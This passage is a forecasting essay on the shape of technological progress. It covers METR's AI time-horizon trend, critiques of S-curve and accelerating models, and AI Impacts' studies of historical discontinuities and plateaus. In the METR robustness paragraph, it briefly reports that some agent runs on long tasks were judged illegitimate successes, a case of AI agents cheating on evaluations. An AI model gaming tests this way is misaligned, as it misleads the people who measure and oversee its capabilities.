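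A better course is to measure the volatility of AI prices directly, using quarterly figures to get more than three changes. This would improve the estimate of volatility but hardly improve the estimate of drift, which depends only on the first and last prices in the record. Splitting three and a half years into 14 quarters adds no information about the long-run rate, which only a longer record can provide.

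## Choosing the shape of the curve

Hindcasts on old price records assume that a technology keeps the same average rate of improvement. AI forecasters disagree about whether that holds. Some expect progress to level off, some expect it to keep getting faster, and others think it sped up once, around 2024, and will now hold the new pace. Each view corresponds to a different curve, and curves that nearly match over the past and the next few months can give very different dates for later milestones.

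### Four shapes

In the formulas below, *P* is performance, *P₀* is performance at the start, *t* is time and *T* is how long the first doubling takes.

| Shape | Formula | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | P = P₀ · 2^(t/T) | Always *T* |
| Faster than exponential | P = P₀ · (1 − αt/T)^(−c), where c = −ln 2 / ln(1 − α) | Each doubling takes a fraction α less time than the last |
| S-curve | P = L / (1 + (L/P₀ − 1) · 2^(−t/T)) | About *T* at first, then longer and longer as *P* nears the ceiling *L* |
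| Trend with a break | P = P₀ · 2^(t/T) up to the date *b*, then P(b) · 2^((t−b)/U) | *T* before the break, *U* after it |

Under the second formula, performance becomes infinite at t = T/α. If the first doubling takes 10 months and α is 10%, the next ones take 9 months, 8.1 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into 100 months. The formula can therefore at best approximate progress for some period before that date. Other curves grow faster than exponentially without ever becoming infinite.

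The exponential has the best record for single technologies over a decade or two. In Farmer and Lafond's longest hindcasts, progress tended to be slower than forecast, which is evidence against a general tendency to speed up.

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, William Nordhaus (2007) estimated that computing performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand, with a major break in the trend around the Second World War. In *Superexponential long-term trends in information technology*, Nagy, Farmer and two co-authors (2011) studied six long records of storing, transmitting and processing information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. They rejected a constant exponential for all six, but could not reject growth with ever shorter doubling times.

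These two findings are compatible. If growth was slow before electronic machines and fast after them, doubling times are shorter late in the record than early, so a test that compares only a constant exponential with a smoothly accelerating curve will favour the accelerating curve. The forecasts differ, though, because a smoothly accelerating curve keeps speeding up, while growth after a single break stays at its new rate until somebody invents another way of computing.

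Kurzweil's "cascade of S-curves", as Fisher and Severini describe it, combines the shapes. If he is right, finding that one AI technique is reaching its limit is weak evidence about AI as a whole, unless no other technique is ready to replace it.

### Why early data cannot show the ceiling

Suppose performance starts at 1 and at first doubles every year. The table compares an exponential with two S-curves, which have ceilings of 1,000 and 100.

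| Year | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

After three years, the largest gap between the curves is about 7%. If measurements are off by 10%, a forecaster cannot tell whether the curve has a ceiling of 100, a ceiling of 1,000 or no ceiling. By year 10, the forecasts differ by a factor of 11.

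Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis measured the size of this problem in 1994 by fitting about 35,000 S-curves to simulated data. They found that a forecaster whose data cover at least the lower half of the curve, with errors below 10%, can estimate the ceiling to within 20% at 90% confidence. In the example, the curve with a ceiling of 100 reaches its halfway point of 50 after 6.6 years. The exponential would be at 99 by then, so the slowdown is already obvious without fitting.

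### METR's time horizon

Most of the argument about the shape of AI progress concerns one measure, METR's time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the estimate takes four steps:

1. METR pays professionals to attempt self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, or an expert's estimate where too few people succeeded.
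2. An AI agent attempts each task, usually six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The length at which this curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people in the comparison were new to each task, so METR likens a two-hour task to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours.

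The first result came from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), which reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date.

Later estimates show faster growth. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts METR's doubling time for models since 2023 at about 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158, as of October 2026. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A doubling time of seven months means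 3.3-fold growth a year, 129 days means 7-fold, and 3.6 months means 10-fold.

The horizon of any one model is much less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the difference between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Such an error multiplies every horizon by the same number, which raises or lowers the trend line without changing its slope. The slope would be wrong if METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not check. Cheating is another source of error. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate.

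A doubling may also mean different things at different lengths. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for AI, instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential trend, but the curve probably exaggerates progress in the years when the best models were passing through that range. (GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes.)

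Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that saying AI improves exponentially requires a scale on which each extra unit is the same amount of improvement, as a degree is on a thermometer. He argues that no such scale of AI capability exists. This undermines statements about capability in general, but it matters less to a forecaster who only wants to know when the time horizon will reach a month, because hours of human work are well defined whether or not they measure ability evenly.

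The tasks also cover only work that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, although newer models came closer than those of a year before. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026, so for messy work the slope may be wrong as well as the level.

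### Evidence for a break

The drop in doubling time from seven months to about four looks like a break in the trend. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. Extending that for a year gives about 16 hours at the old rate and about 35 at the 129-day rate. GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon is much closer to the second figure, although METR changed its tasks between the two measurements.

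Forecasters who relied on the older rate fell behind quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes her January 2026 forecast that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, which was slightly above the long-run trend in case progress had sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) projected AI's abilities to 2030 by extending one straight line through ten GPT models released since 2019. A single line averages the slow years with the fast ones, so it will forecast too little progress if the faster rate lasts.

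*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the jump to 10-fold annual growth, links that jump to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. The essay predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizable share of computing budgets and spending on it could no longer grow much faster than the budgets themselves. The November 2026 estimate shows no slowdown yet.

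A second measure shows a break at about the same time. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. The best models without reasoning gained 6 points a year.

The index also helps to distinguish a break from continuing acceleration, because growth after a break should be steady. The best score rose at 14.8 points a year from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. These nearly identical rates support a break and show no further acceleration up to June 2026.

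Progress within one company may have been less steady. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), its main finding is that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the difference. METR adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

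The public scores show a similar but smaller change. Anthropic's best model gained about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025 and about 22 a year from then to June 2026. Some of that speedup was catching up, since Anthropic began the second period about three points behind OpenAI and ended it slightly ahead. A company can speed up this way while the frontier advances at a constant rate.

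### The case for an S-curve

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025. Its fit put the inflection point, where an S-curve stops steepening and begins to flatten, at 6 June 2025. METR's own S-curve, fitted to data that ended a few months earlier, had put the inflection point far in the future. Debecker and Modis would predict that a few extra models could change the estimate this much.

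The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two errors are not directly comparable. They fitted their curve by minimizing errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimized errors in the logarithm of the horizon, and the S-curve has an extra parameter. They aimed to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and they call continued exponential growth plausible.

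The curve has since failed as a forecast. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's time-horizon estimates for two models from either side of June 2025, 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4. A curve with its inflection point between those estimates has a ceiling of a little over three hours. Opus 4.5 passed that before the end of 2025, and the best models are now at more than ten times that ceiling.

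Ge and colleagues also offer an argument that doesn't depend on this fit. They treat a model's horizon as the product of two abilities, a basic one from data and size and an extra one from reasoning, each following its own S-curve. They prove that a product of S-curves with staggered inflection points grows exponentially at first, slows each time a component levels off, and finally plateaus. On this view, horizons have kept growing because reasoning arrived just as gains from size ran out, and they will stop growing unless a new source of gains follows reasoning.

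Their estimates put the inflection point for basic ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. An S-curve's proportional growth rate has fallen by half at its inflection point, so horizons should have been growing much more slowly by late 2026, but they were not. Developers may have found another component, or the estimate for reasoning may have been too early. The model cannot predict when the next component will arrive, and a long-range forecast depends on that.

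### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

Research groups have argued for a curve steeper than an exponential on several grounds, mostly about how tasks get harder and how AI affects its own development. AI 2027, the scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, came with a model of when AI would match the best human coders. In one version, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before, starting from a horizon of 15 minutes (at 80% success) and a doubling time of 4.5 months.

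Critics pointed out that with those numbers T/α is 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2029, and the date is the same even if the starting horizon is a nanosecond. The original model treated the 10% as certain, although it was one of the model's most important assumptions and the forecasters offered little evidence for it. A later version added uncertainty. The critics also drew two accelerating curves that fitted the same data closely. One reached infinity by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of only a few months at that date.

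The model allowed separately for AI speeding up AI research. Running its formula backwards implied that research in early 2025 was about two thirds faster than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had put the gain from AI tools at 3% to 30%. The model's curve also rose too fast at first. A commenter on tdo's thread noted that the AI 2027 line put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, and GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes that August. According to Metavert, METR's estimates reached three to four hours with models that came out in 2026, so the line was months early.

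The project replaced this model in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) still starts from METR's trend and a guess about which horizon would be enough to automate all of an AI company's coding. It then adjusts the trend in three ways:

1. Growth in computing power, investment and staff will probably slow, which bends the curve down.
2. AI will do more of the research that improves AI, which bends it up.
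3. Each doubling of the horizon may be easier than the last, which also bends it up.

The third adjustment depends on the argument that someone who can do a one-month task can probably do a two-month task, whereas going from one hour to two may require new skills. The project also argues that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so its horizon must become infinite.

That last inference is doubtful. METR scores an agent by whether it succeeds, and people's success rates fall as tasks get longer. An AI could beat every human at every task length and still fail more than half the time on tasks beyond some very long but finite length. The claim about skills is also hard to apply to AI, because it has far fewer examples of year-long projects to learn from than of hour-long ones.

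*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post on LessWrong, describes another way the horizon could become infinite, based on the curve that METR fits to each model. The logarithm of the odds of success is a − b · log₂(task length), so the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b). If newer models lose less accuracy as tasks get longer, *b* shrinks, and the horizon grows without limit as *b* approaches zero, even though *a* improves only gradually. The post notes that the estimates of *b* are noisy. Nguyen and Fithian's tests also weaken the case for a shrinking *b*, because giving every model the same *b* predicted held-out results better than separate values on 11 of 12 measures.

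The December model moved the forecast for full coding automation back by three to five years, mostly because the project now expects AI to speed up research less before that point. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, got a median of late 2030 with his settings. He moved it to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data, with an 80% range from 2027 to 2085. Changing only one assumption, so that every doubling is equally hard, reportedly moves the model's date to 2042. The assumption that doublings get easier therefore shifts the forecast by about a decade, though the evidence for it is thin.

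Evidence for the second adjustment has become stronger. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes AI's effect on its own progress as a loop. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. If each pass through the loop produces more improvement than the last, progress accelerates even with a fixed amount of computing power. Davidson thinks METR's findings at Anthropic show that the first link is much stronger than he had believed. The second link could still fail because researchers need computers to run experiments. Even if a doubling of speed does not hit that limit, a tenfold increase might.

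### When shape matters more than rate

The dates below come from different curves that all pass through a time horizon of 40 hours in November 2026. The first three also pass through 24 minutes two years earlier, the value you get by extending a 3.6-month doubling time backwards. The last two are exponentials with the doubling times at either end of METR's 95% interval, to show how much the uncertainty in the rate affects the dates. A working month is 167 hours and a working year is 2,000.

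| Curve | Horizon in November 2025 | Reaches a working month | Reaches a working year | Reaches ten working years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every 3.6 months | 4.0 hours | July 2027 | July 2028 | July 2029 |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 2.7 hours | April 2027 | October 2027 | February 2028 |
| S-curve, ceiling of 1,000 hours | 4.0 hours | July 2027 | Never | Never |
| Exponential, doubling every 104 days | 3.5 hours | June 2027 | June 2028 | June 2029 |
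| Exponential, doubling every 158 days | 8.1 hours | October 2027 | April 2029 | October 2030 |

The first three curves are hard to tell apart using past data. The S-curve and the exponential differ by less than 2% in the middle of the two years, and the accelerating curve is lower by a factor of 1.5, which is less than the possible error in the horizons. Opus 4.5's actual horizon of five hours is closer to the exponential but doesn't rule out the others.

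For the working month, the choice of shape moves the forecast date by three or four months, and so does uncertainty in the rate. For the working year, uncertainty in the rate moves the date by ten months, but changing the shape can move it from 2027 to never. A forecaster looking about a year ahead can therefore use the recent exponential and concentrate on measuring its rate. For longer forecasts, she would do better to divide her probability among several shapes than to refine the rate of one.

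How far ahead a forecaster has to look depends on the level she is forecasting. One AI 2027 forecaster set the horizon of a superhuman coder at six weeks, and another set it at ten years. At 50% success, these curves all reach six weeks by January 2028. The earliest reaches ten years in February 2028, and at least one never does.

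## How often stagnation ends in a sudden rise

Some technologies barely improve for decades and then speed up sharply. From antiquity to the Second World War, the most intense light people could produce grew by less than half a percent a year. Over the next 65 years it grew by a factor of about ten quadrillion. Extrapolating the earlier trend would have badly underestimated this growth, but it would also be a mistake to expect every stagnant technology to take off. Most of the evidence on how often stagnation ends in a sudden rise comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studied older technologies to find out whether AI is likely to improve abruptly.

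### How AI Impacts found and measured jumps

The group collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have improved abruptly. Some came from questions on Facebook and Quora and from a bounty for good examples, and researchers found others by searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. As AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains, they then looked for data on measures that each technology should have improved, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day. They dropped suggestions without usable data, and about fifty remain unexamined or unfinished. The finished part, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), covers 38 trends in 21 areas. (Katja Grace's summary, *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), opens with 37 trends and then uses 38.)

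For each new record, the researchers worked out how many years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the gain, and subtracted the years that had passed since the last record. Suppose the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and the trend was 2 units a year. A new record of 800 units is a gain of 200, or 100 years of progress at that trend, so the discontinuity is 95 years. They noted every discontinuity of more than ten years and classed those of at least 100 years as large.

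Because of the subtraction, a technology that stagnates for a century and then makes up all the missed progress at once counts as having no discontinuity. The method therefore misses periods of stagnation when the jump that follows only returns the technology to its earlier trend.

Old records are often sparse or erratic, and a trend line fitted to them will often miss the next point by decades. Grace therefore judged whether each jump clearly departed from its earlier trend, and called those that did "robust".

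| | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Robust | Over 100 years and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 15 | 10 |

People usually quote a count of ten large robust discontinuities and 53 smaller or less robust ones. This is a count of events, and one event can cause jumps in several trends. An Egyptian pyramid, for example, set records in three measures of building height. People discussing the project also cite 68 jumps in 17 trends, a count that apparently comes from an earlier stage of the same work.

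These are the ten events:

| Event | Measure | Size of the jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Structure height | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
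| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

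The five smaller robust events, according to AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014), include the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa.

About a third of the trends (12 of 38) had a large robust jump at some point, yet AI Impacts has described jumps of even ten years as rare. Both can be true because the trends cover long histories. On average, a trend had about one large robust jump per thousand years.

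The researchers searched for jumps, so they treat these frequencies as a loose upper bound for technology in general. The twelve trends also overlap in subject, since three concern building height, three concern crossing the Atlantic and two concern ship size.

### A slow past makes any jump look large

For an exponential trend, the years of progress in a jump equal the natural logarithm of the improvement factor divided by the earlier trend's yearly growth in logs. A tenfold improvement has a natural logarithm of 2.30, so it equals about 115 years of progress if the earlier trend grew by 2% a year and 1,150 years if it grew by 0.2%. It equals 23 years of progress for solar modules, about 5 years for the median hardware series and less than 11 months for the price of a fixed AI score.

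AI can hardly have a discontinuity by this method, because the price of a fixed score would have to fall about 150-billion-fold at once to jump ten years ahead of its trend. AI Impacts checked two AI trends, image recognition and chess, and found no jump of ten years in either. The largest in chess was four years, in 2008. AI could still change in ways that feel very abrupt to the people affected, because a tenfold gain in a month would count as a jump of less than a year.

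The size of a sudden rise also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the warships that AI Impacts used to estimate that trend had been growing faster than exponentially, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbola fitted to them. That hyperbola implied infinitely large ships by the late 1860s, but nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

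### Light, explosives and the Atlantic

For most of history, the most intense light came from focused sunlight. During the Manhattan Project, scientists needed very short, bright flashes to photograph implosions, and made them by setting off explosives in argon gas. These argon flashes, first used in 1943, were about 1,000 years ahead of the trend, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity*.

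The much better-known laser caused no discontinuity when it arrived in 1960, because the argon flash had already set a steep recent trend. Lasers mattered because they improved so fast. Their maximum intensity rose by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years, or about one doubling every six months.

AI Impacts puts growth in light intensity after 1943 at 190% a year, while Grace gives 90%. The best lasers are about 10¹⁶ times as intense as an argon flash, which works out to 76% a year over 65 years, so Grace's figure is much closer. The 190% may be a yearly growth factor of 1.9 written as a percentage.

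Little of the delay came from missing science. Charles Townes, one of the laser's inventors, thought that some physicists had understood all the necessary physics by 1930. Hardly anyone was trying to raise peak intensity, so the centuries of slow progress are better evidence of low demand than of difficulty. Stagnation in a field with thousands of full-time researchers would be much stronger evidence of difficulty.

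Explosives improved even more slowly. Over about a thousand years, their energy per kilogram rose from roughly half that of TNT to twice that of TNT, a gain of 0.0014 a year in natural log terms. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times TNT, a further gain of 7.7, equal to roughly 5,600 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives about 7,000 years using the full data, and over 3,000 under other assumptions about the trend.

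Nuclear weapons did not make explosions cheaper, at least at first. A ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 2014 dollars, while the same energy from an early plutonium bomb cost about $16,800 to produce, or $111,000 including a share of the development cost. The TNT price covers only the explosive, so a complete conventional bomb would have cost more. A forecaster who tracked cost per unit, as the datasets of older technologies mostly do, would have seen no jump in 1945.

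The jump had a physical cause. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, points out that matter typically stores about 100,000 times as much nuclear energy as chemical energy per kilogram, with an empty gap of about three orders of magnitude between the two. Physicists who knew these energies could have predicted the size of the jump, but no trend in chemical explosives would have revealed it.

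Until 1858, messages crossed the Atlantic only by ship, which took more than a week. The first telegraph cable took about 16 hours to send a 98-word message and failed within weeks. A ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* measures the time to send 140 characters, a length the researchers chose somewhat arbitrarily. A measure based on long letters would have shown no jump.

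Telegraphs had already been improving on land, but they entered this record only once somebody laid a cable across the ocean. Aircraft also improved before they could cross it. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane flew at about 30 miles an hour, which would have put it about six years ahead of the ships if it had been able to cross the Atlantic. But planes could not fly that far until 1919, and by then they were four times as fast as the fastest liner.

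Missiles made the jump in speed unavoidable, because an unpowered projectile must travel at thousands of miles an hour to cross an ocean. Grace thinks a forecaster who had tracked the speed of rockets as well as planes could have predicted the jump. In such cases, the stagnation appears only in the record of the older technology.

### Jumps and changes of speed

A jump matters more for a long-range forecast if fast progress continues afterwards. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity.

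| Measure | Change of method | Rate before | Rate after | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light intensity | Argon flash, then lasers | 0.4% a year | About 90% a year | About 1,000 years |
| Warmest superconductor | New ceramic materials, 1986–87 | 0.41 °C a year | 5.7 °C a year | 140 years |
| Airspeed record | Fairey Delta 2 jet, 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | 19 years |
| Land speed record | Jet-propelled cars | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | None on a single linear trend |
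| Book production | Printing press | Doubling in 104 years | Doubling in 43 years | Several, none robust |
| Telecommunications | Optical fibre | Doubling in 6 years | Doubling in 2 years | None on the best-fitting curve |

Grace calls the link a quick observation that needs checking. Part of it comes from the method, because the researchers waited for a third point before recognizing a faster trend. The first records of a fast period were therefore measured against the earlier, slower trend and easily counted as jumps.

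Optical fibre changed the rate of progress in telecommunications without a sudden jump. Engineers measure performance by multiplying the amount of data a line can carry by the distance it can cover before the signal needs a boost. On this measure, fibre arrived 27 years ahead of a simple exponential trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) prefers a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially, which fits the data since 1840 better and leaves no discontinuity of ten years or more. The data also omit improvements to copper cables. With these included, the researchers think fibre was probably only about twice as good as copper when it appeared, or six years ahead of the trend. The page warns of uncorrected errors, which its researchers think probably do not affect the conclusion.

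Discontinuities were most common in trends that did not measure the main purpose of a technology. The 16 trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Six trends that came close to measuring what the product was for had two discontinuities in total, neither of them large. This is weak evidence that the price of AI, which buyers care about directly, will change more smoothly than a specialized ability that nobody was trying to improve.

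### Poor first versions and fast improvement

The physicist Rick Korzekwa, who did much of the AI Impacts research, describes what the cases have in common in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022). He leaves out ships and tall buildings, which he thinks mostly reflected somebody's wish to build something huge. Four patterns seemed to recur:

1. The first version is almost always nearly useless. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, the first laser made a spot too dim to photograph for publication, and the first equipment for purifying penicillin could not make enough to save the first patient.
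2. Improvement then speeds up. The speed of sailing ships across the Atlantic doubled in roughly 300 years, the speed of steamships doubled in about 50, and the speed of aircraft doubled twice in less than 40.
3. Smaller, less famous advances come first, often after a long stagnation. Before the laser came the argon flash, and before penicillin came a drug that doctors called the "magic bullet".
4. Experts disagree about what will work until it does. The telegraph engineers disagreed about how signals travel through very long cables, and this eventually led to the failure of the first one.

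Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception to the first pattern, that first versions tend to be poor. The Manhattan Project needed a usable bomb quickly and had very little fissile material, so its engineers solved many practical problems before they tested anything. The usual reason for a poor first version is that inventors can reach a milestone sooner by ignoring everything else. For example, to get a First World War bomber across the Atlantic, its builders improved its range and gave up features such as the ability to carry bombs.

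Korzekwa estimates about a 50% chance that at least one of the patterns is mostly wrong. He did not test them statistically, and most of his examples were originally candidates for discontinuities, so they were more likely than other inventions to have a dramatic history. He thinks the third pattern is less robust than the second. Progress in general was accelerating between about 1700 and 1950, so almost any invention of that period would follow some unusually fast progress, whether or not the two were connected.

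Computing is his counterexample to the second pattern, because its performance improved very smoothly even as engineers replaced the underlying technology. That smoothness depends on the period, since Nordhaus found a major break around the Second World War, when electronic machines arrived. A forecaster would class computing as smooth if the record started in 1960, but as a sudden rise if it started in 1900.

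If the third pattern holds, a stagnant field that starts to produce modest advances after decades without any would be more likely to speed up than one that is still producing none. But nobody has counted how often modest advances were not followed by faster progress, and the AI Impacts cases can't be used to estimate this because people suggested them for their famous endings.

### When progress stops

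Jeffrey Heninger, also at AI Impacts, compiled the records of stalled technologies mentioned earlier. By his dates, progress resumed before the end of the data in 14 of the 18 cases, although two of these, both in particle accelerators, were slowdowns and not full stops. Three plateaus had not ended when the data did: the fuel efficiency of farm tractors after 30 years, the efficiency of steam power plants after 10, and the altitude record for crewed flight after 53. The record for the pulling power of locomotives is unclear.

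The 14 periods of stagnation that ended lasted between 5 and 46 years, and half ended within 17 years. The longest was in structure height, where the record barely rose between a television mast built in 1963 and the Burj Khalifa of 2009.

Progress can also slow down soon after a sudden rise. The temperature record for superconductors shot up from 1986 to 1988, then rose much more slowly for 27 years. Land speed records rose very fast for seven years after 1963, then barely improved until 1997. Laser intensity stalled for 19 years after 1976. Some of the rates in the table above therefore describe bursts. Extending the superconductor rate of 5.7 °C a year from 1988 would have given a forecast of about 150 °C over those 27 years, far more than the actual rise.

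AI Impacts lists several possible causes of plateaus. A design may reach its limits, stalling progress until somebody introduces a new one, or falling fuel prices may remove the reason to save fuel. Researchers may move to other work, and several of the plateaus fall during the Second World War. These causes imply different forecasts, since a field that lost its researchers can recover when they return, but a field at a physical limit cannot.

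Some economists and statisticians treat stop-and-start progress as normal. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) modelled the progress of 25 technologies in six markets as steps separated by waits. This model predicted performance better than eight alternatives, including an exponential and three S-curves. Technologies with many past steps tended to improve in smaller steps with shorter waits, while those with long average waits continued to have large steps. A long wait is therefore weak evidence that progress has stopped for good in a field that has always advanced in rare, large steps.

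Some apparent periods of stagnation also result from when records begin. In *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Jeffrey Funk describes a 2015 study of 13 science-based technologies that he did with Magee of the MIT group. Performance and cost improved rapidly, even in the years before anyone sold a product, and most of the gains came from new materials that made better use of a physical effect. Someone who saw only the products on sale would mistake years of steady laboratory progress for stagnation followed by a sudden rise.

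### Fifty technologies from a list

Nuño Sempere tried to avoid AI Impacts' selection problem by starting from a list compiled for other purposes. For *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020), he took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's list of histories of technology and judged whether each had progressed discontinuously, relying mostly on their Wikipedia entries. He decided that 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, or 24% of the 50 technologies.

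Sempere guessed that a closer look would confirm a third of the 12 as large and robust by AI Impacts' standards, or 4 in 50, which he rounded up to about 10%. He also worked out how long each technology took to reach its first big discontinuity, counting from 1750 or from its invention if that was later. The average was 88 years, which implies roughly a 1% chance a year for a technology that has one at all.

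One commenter, who had worked on the AI Impacts investigation, noted that it covered seven of the 12 technologies that Sempere thought plausibly had big discontinuities, and found large robust ones in three. Applying that share to all 12 gives about 5 of the 50 technologies in his sample, close to his own guess. Sempere replied that such small numbers could only show that his estimate was in the right range.

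The commenter also objected that the list mixes whole fields, such as robotics, with single products, such as condoms. A broad field contains many technologies and has more chances to include a jump, so the rate for a single technology should be lower. Sempere split his list into broad and narrow entries and found big discontinuities in 24% of each, but this is a weak test because only 21 entries were broad.

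His judgments are harder to check than measured jumps, and he warns that his interest in discontinuities may have led him to see too many. For instance, he counts transistors as a discontinuity, while Korzekwa offers computer hardware as the standard example of smooth progress. Both can be right, because the transistor was a new device that beat the vacuum tube, but computer performance rose smoothly through the change.

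For AI, Sempere raised his estimate to a 30% chance of a large robust discontinuity, at about 2% a year if there is one. He said he had not made this adjustment in a principled way. One reason for it was that the language model GPT-3 might have been a discontinuity. Commenters disagreed because its developers had spent more on computation and got about the improvement they expected based on earlier models.

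A commenter argued that even a secret government project would not stand out much. If the largest AI projects cost about $100 million and the secret one cost $1 trillion, it would use about 10,000 times as much computation. At the rate AI training computation had been growing, that would put it just under four years ahead of the trend, well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. The figures date from 2020, but the reasoning holds as long as the trend is that steep.

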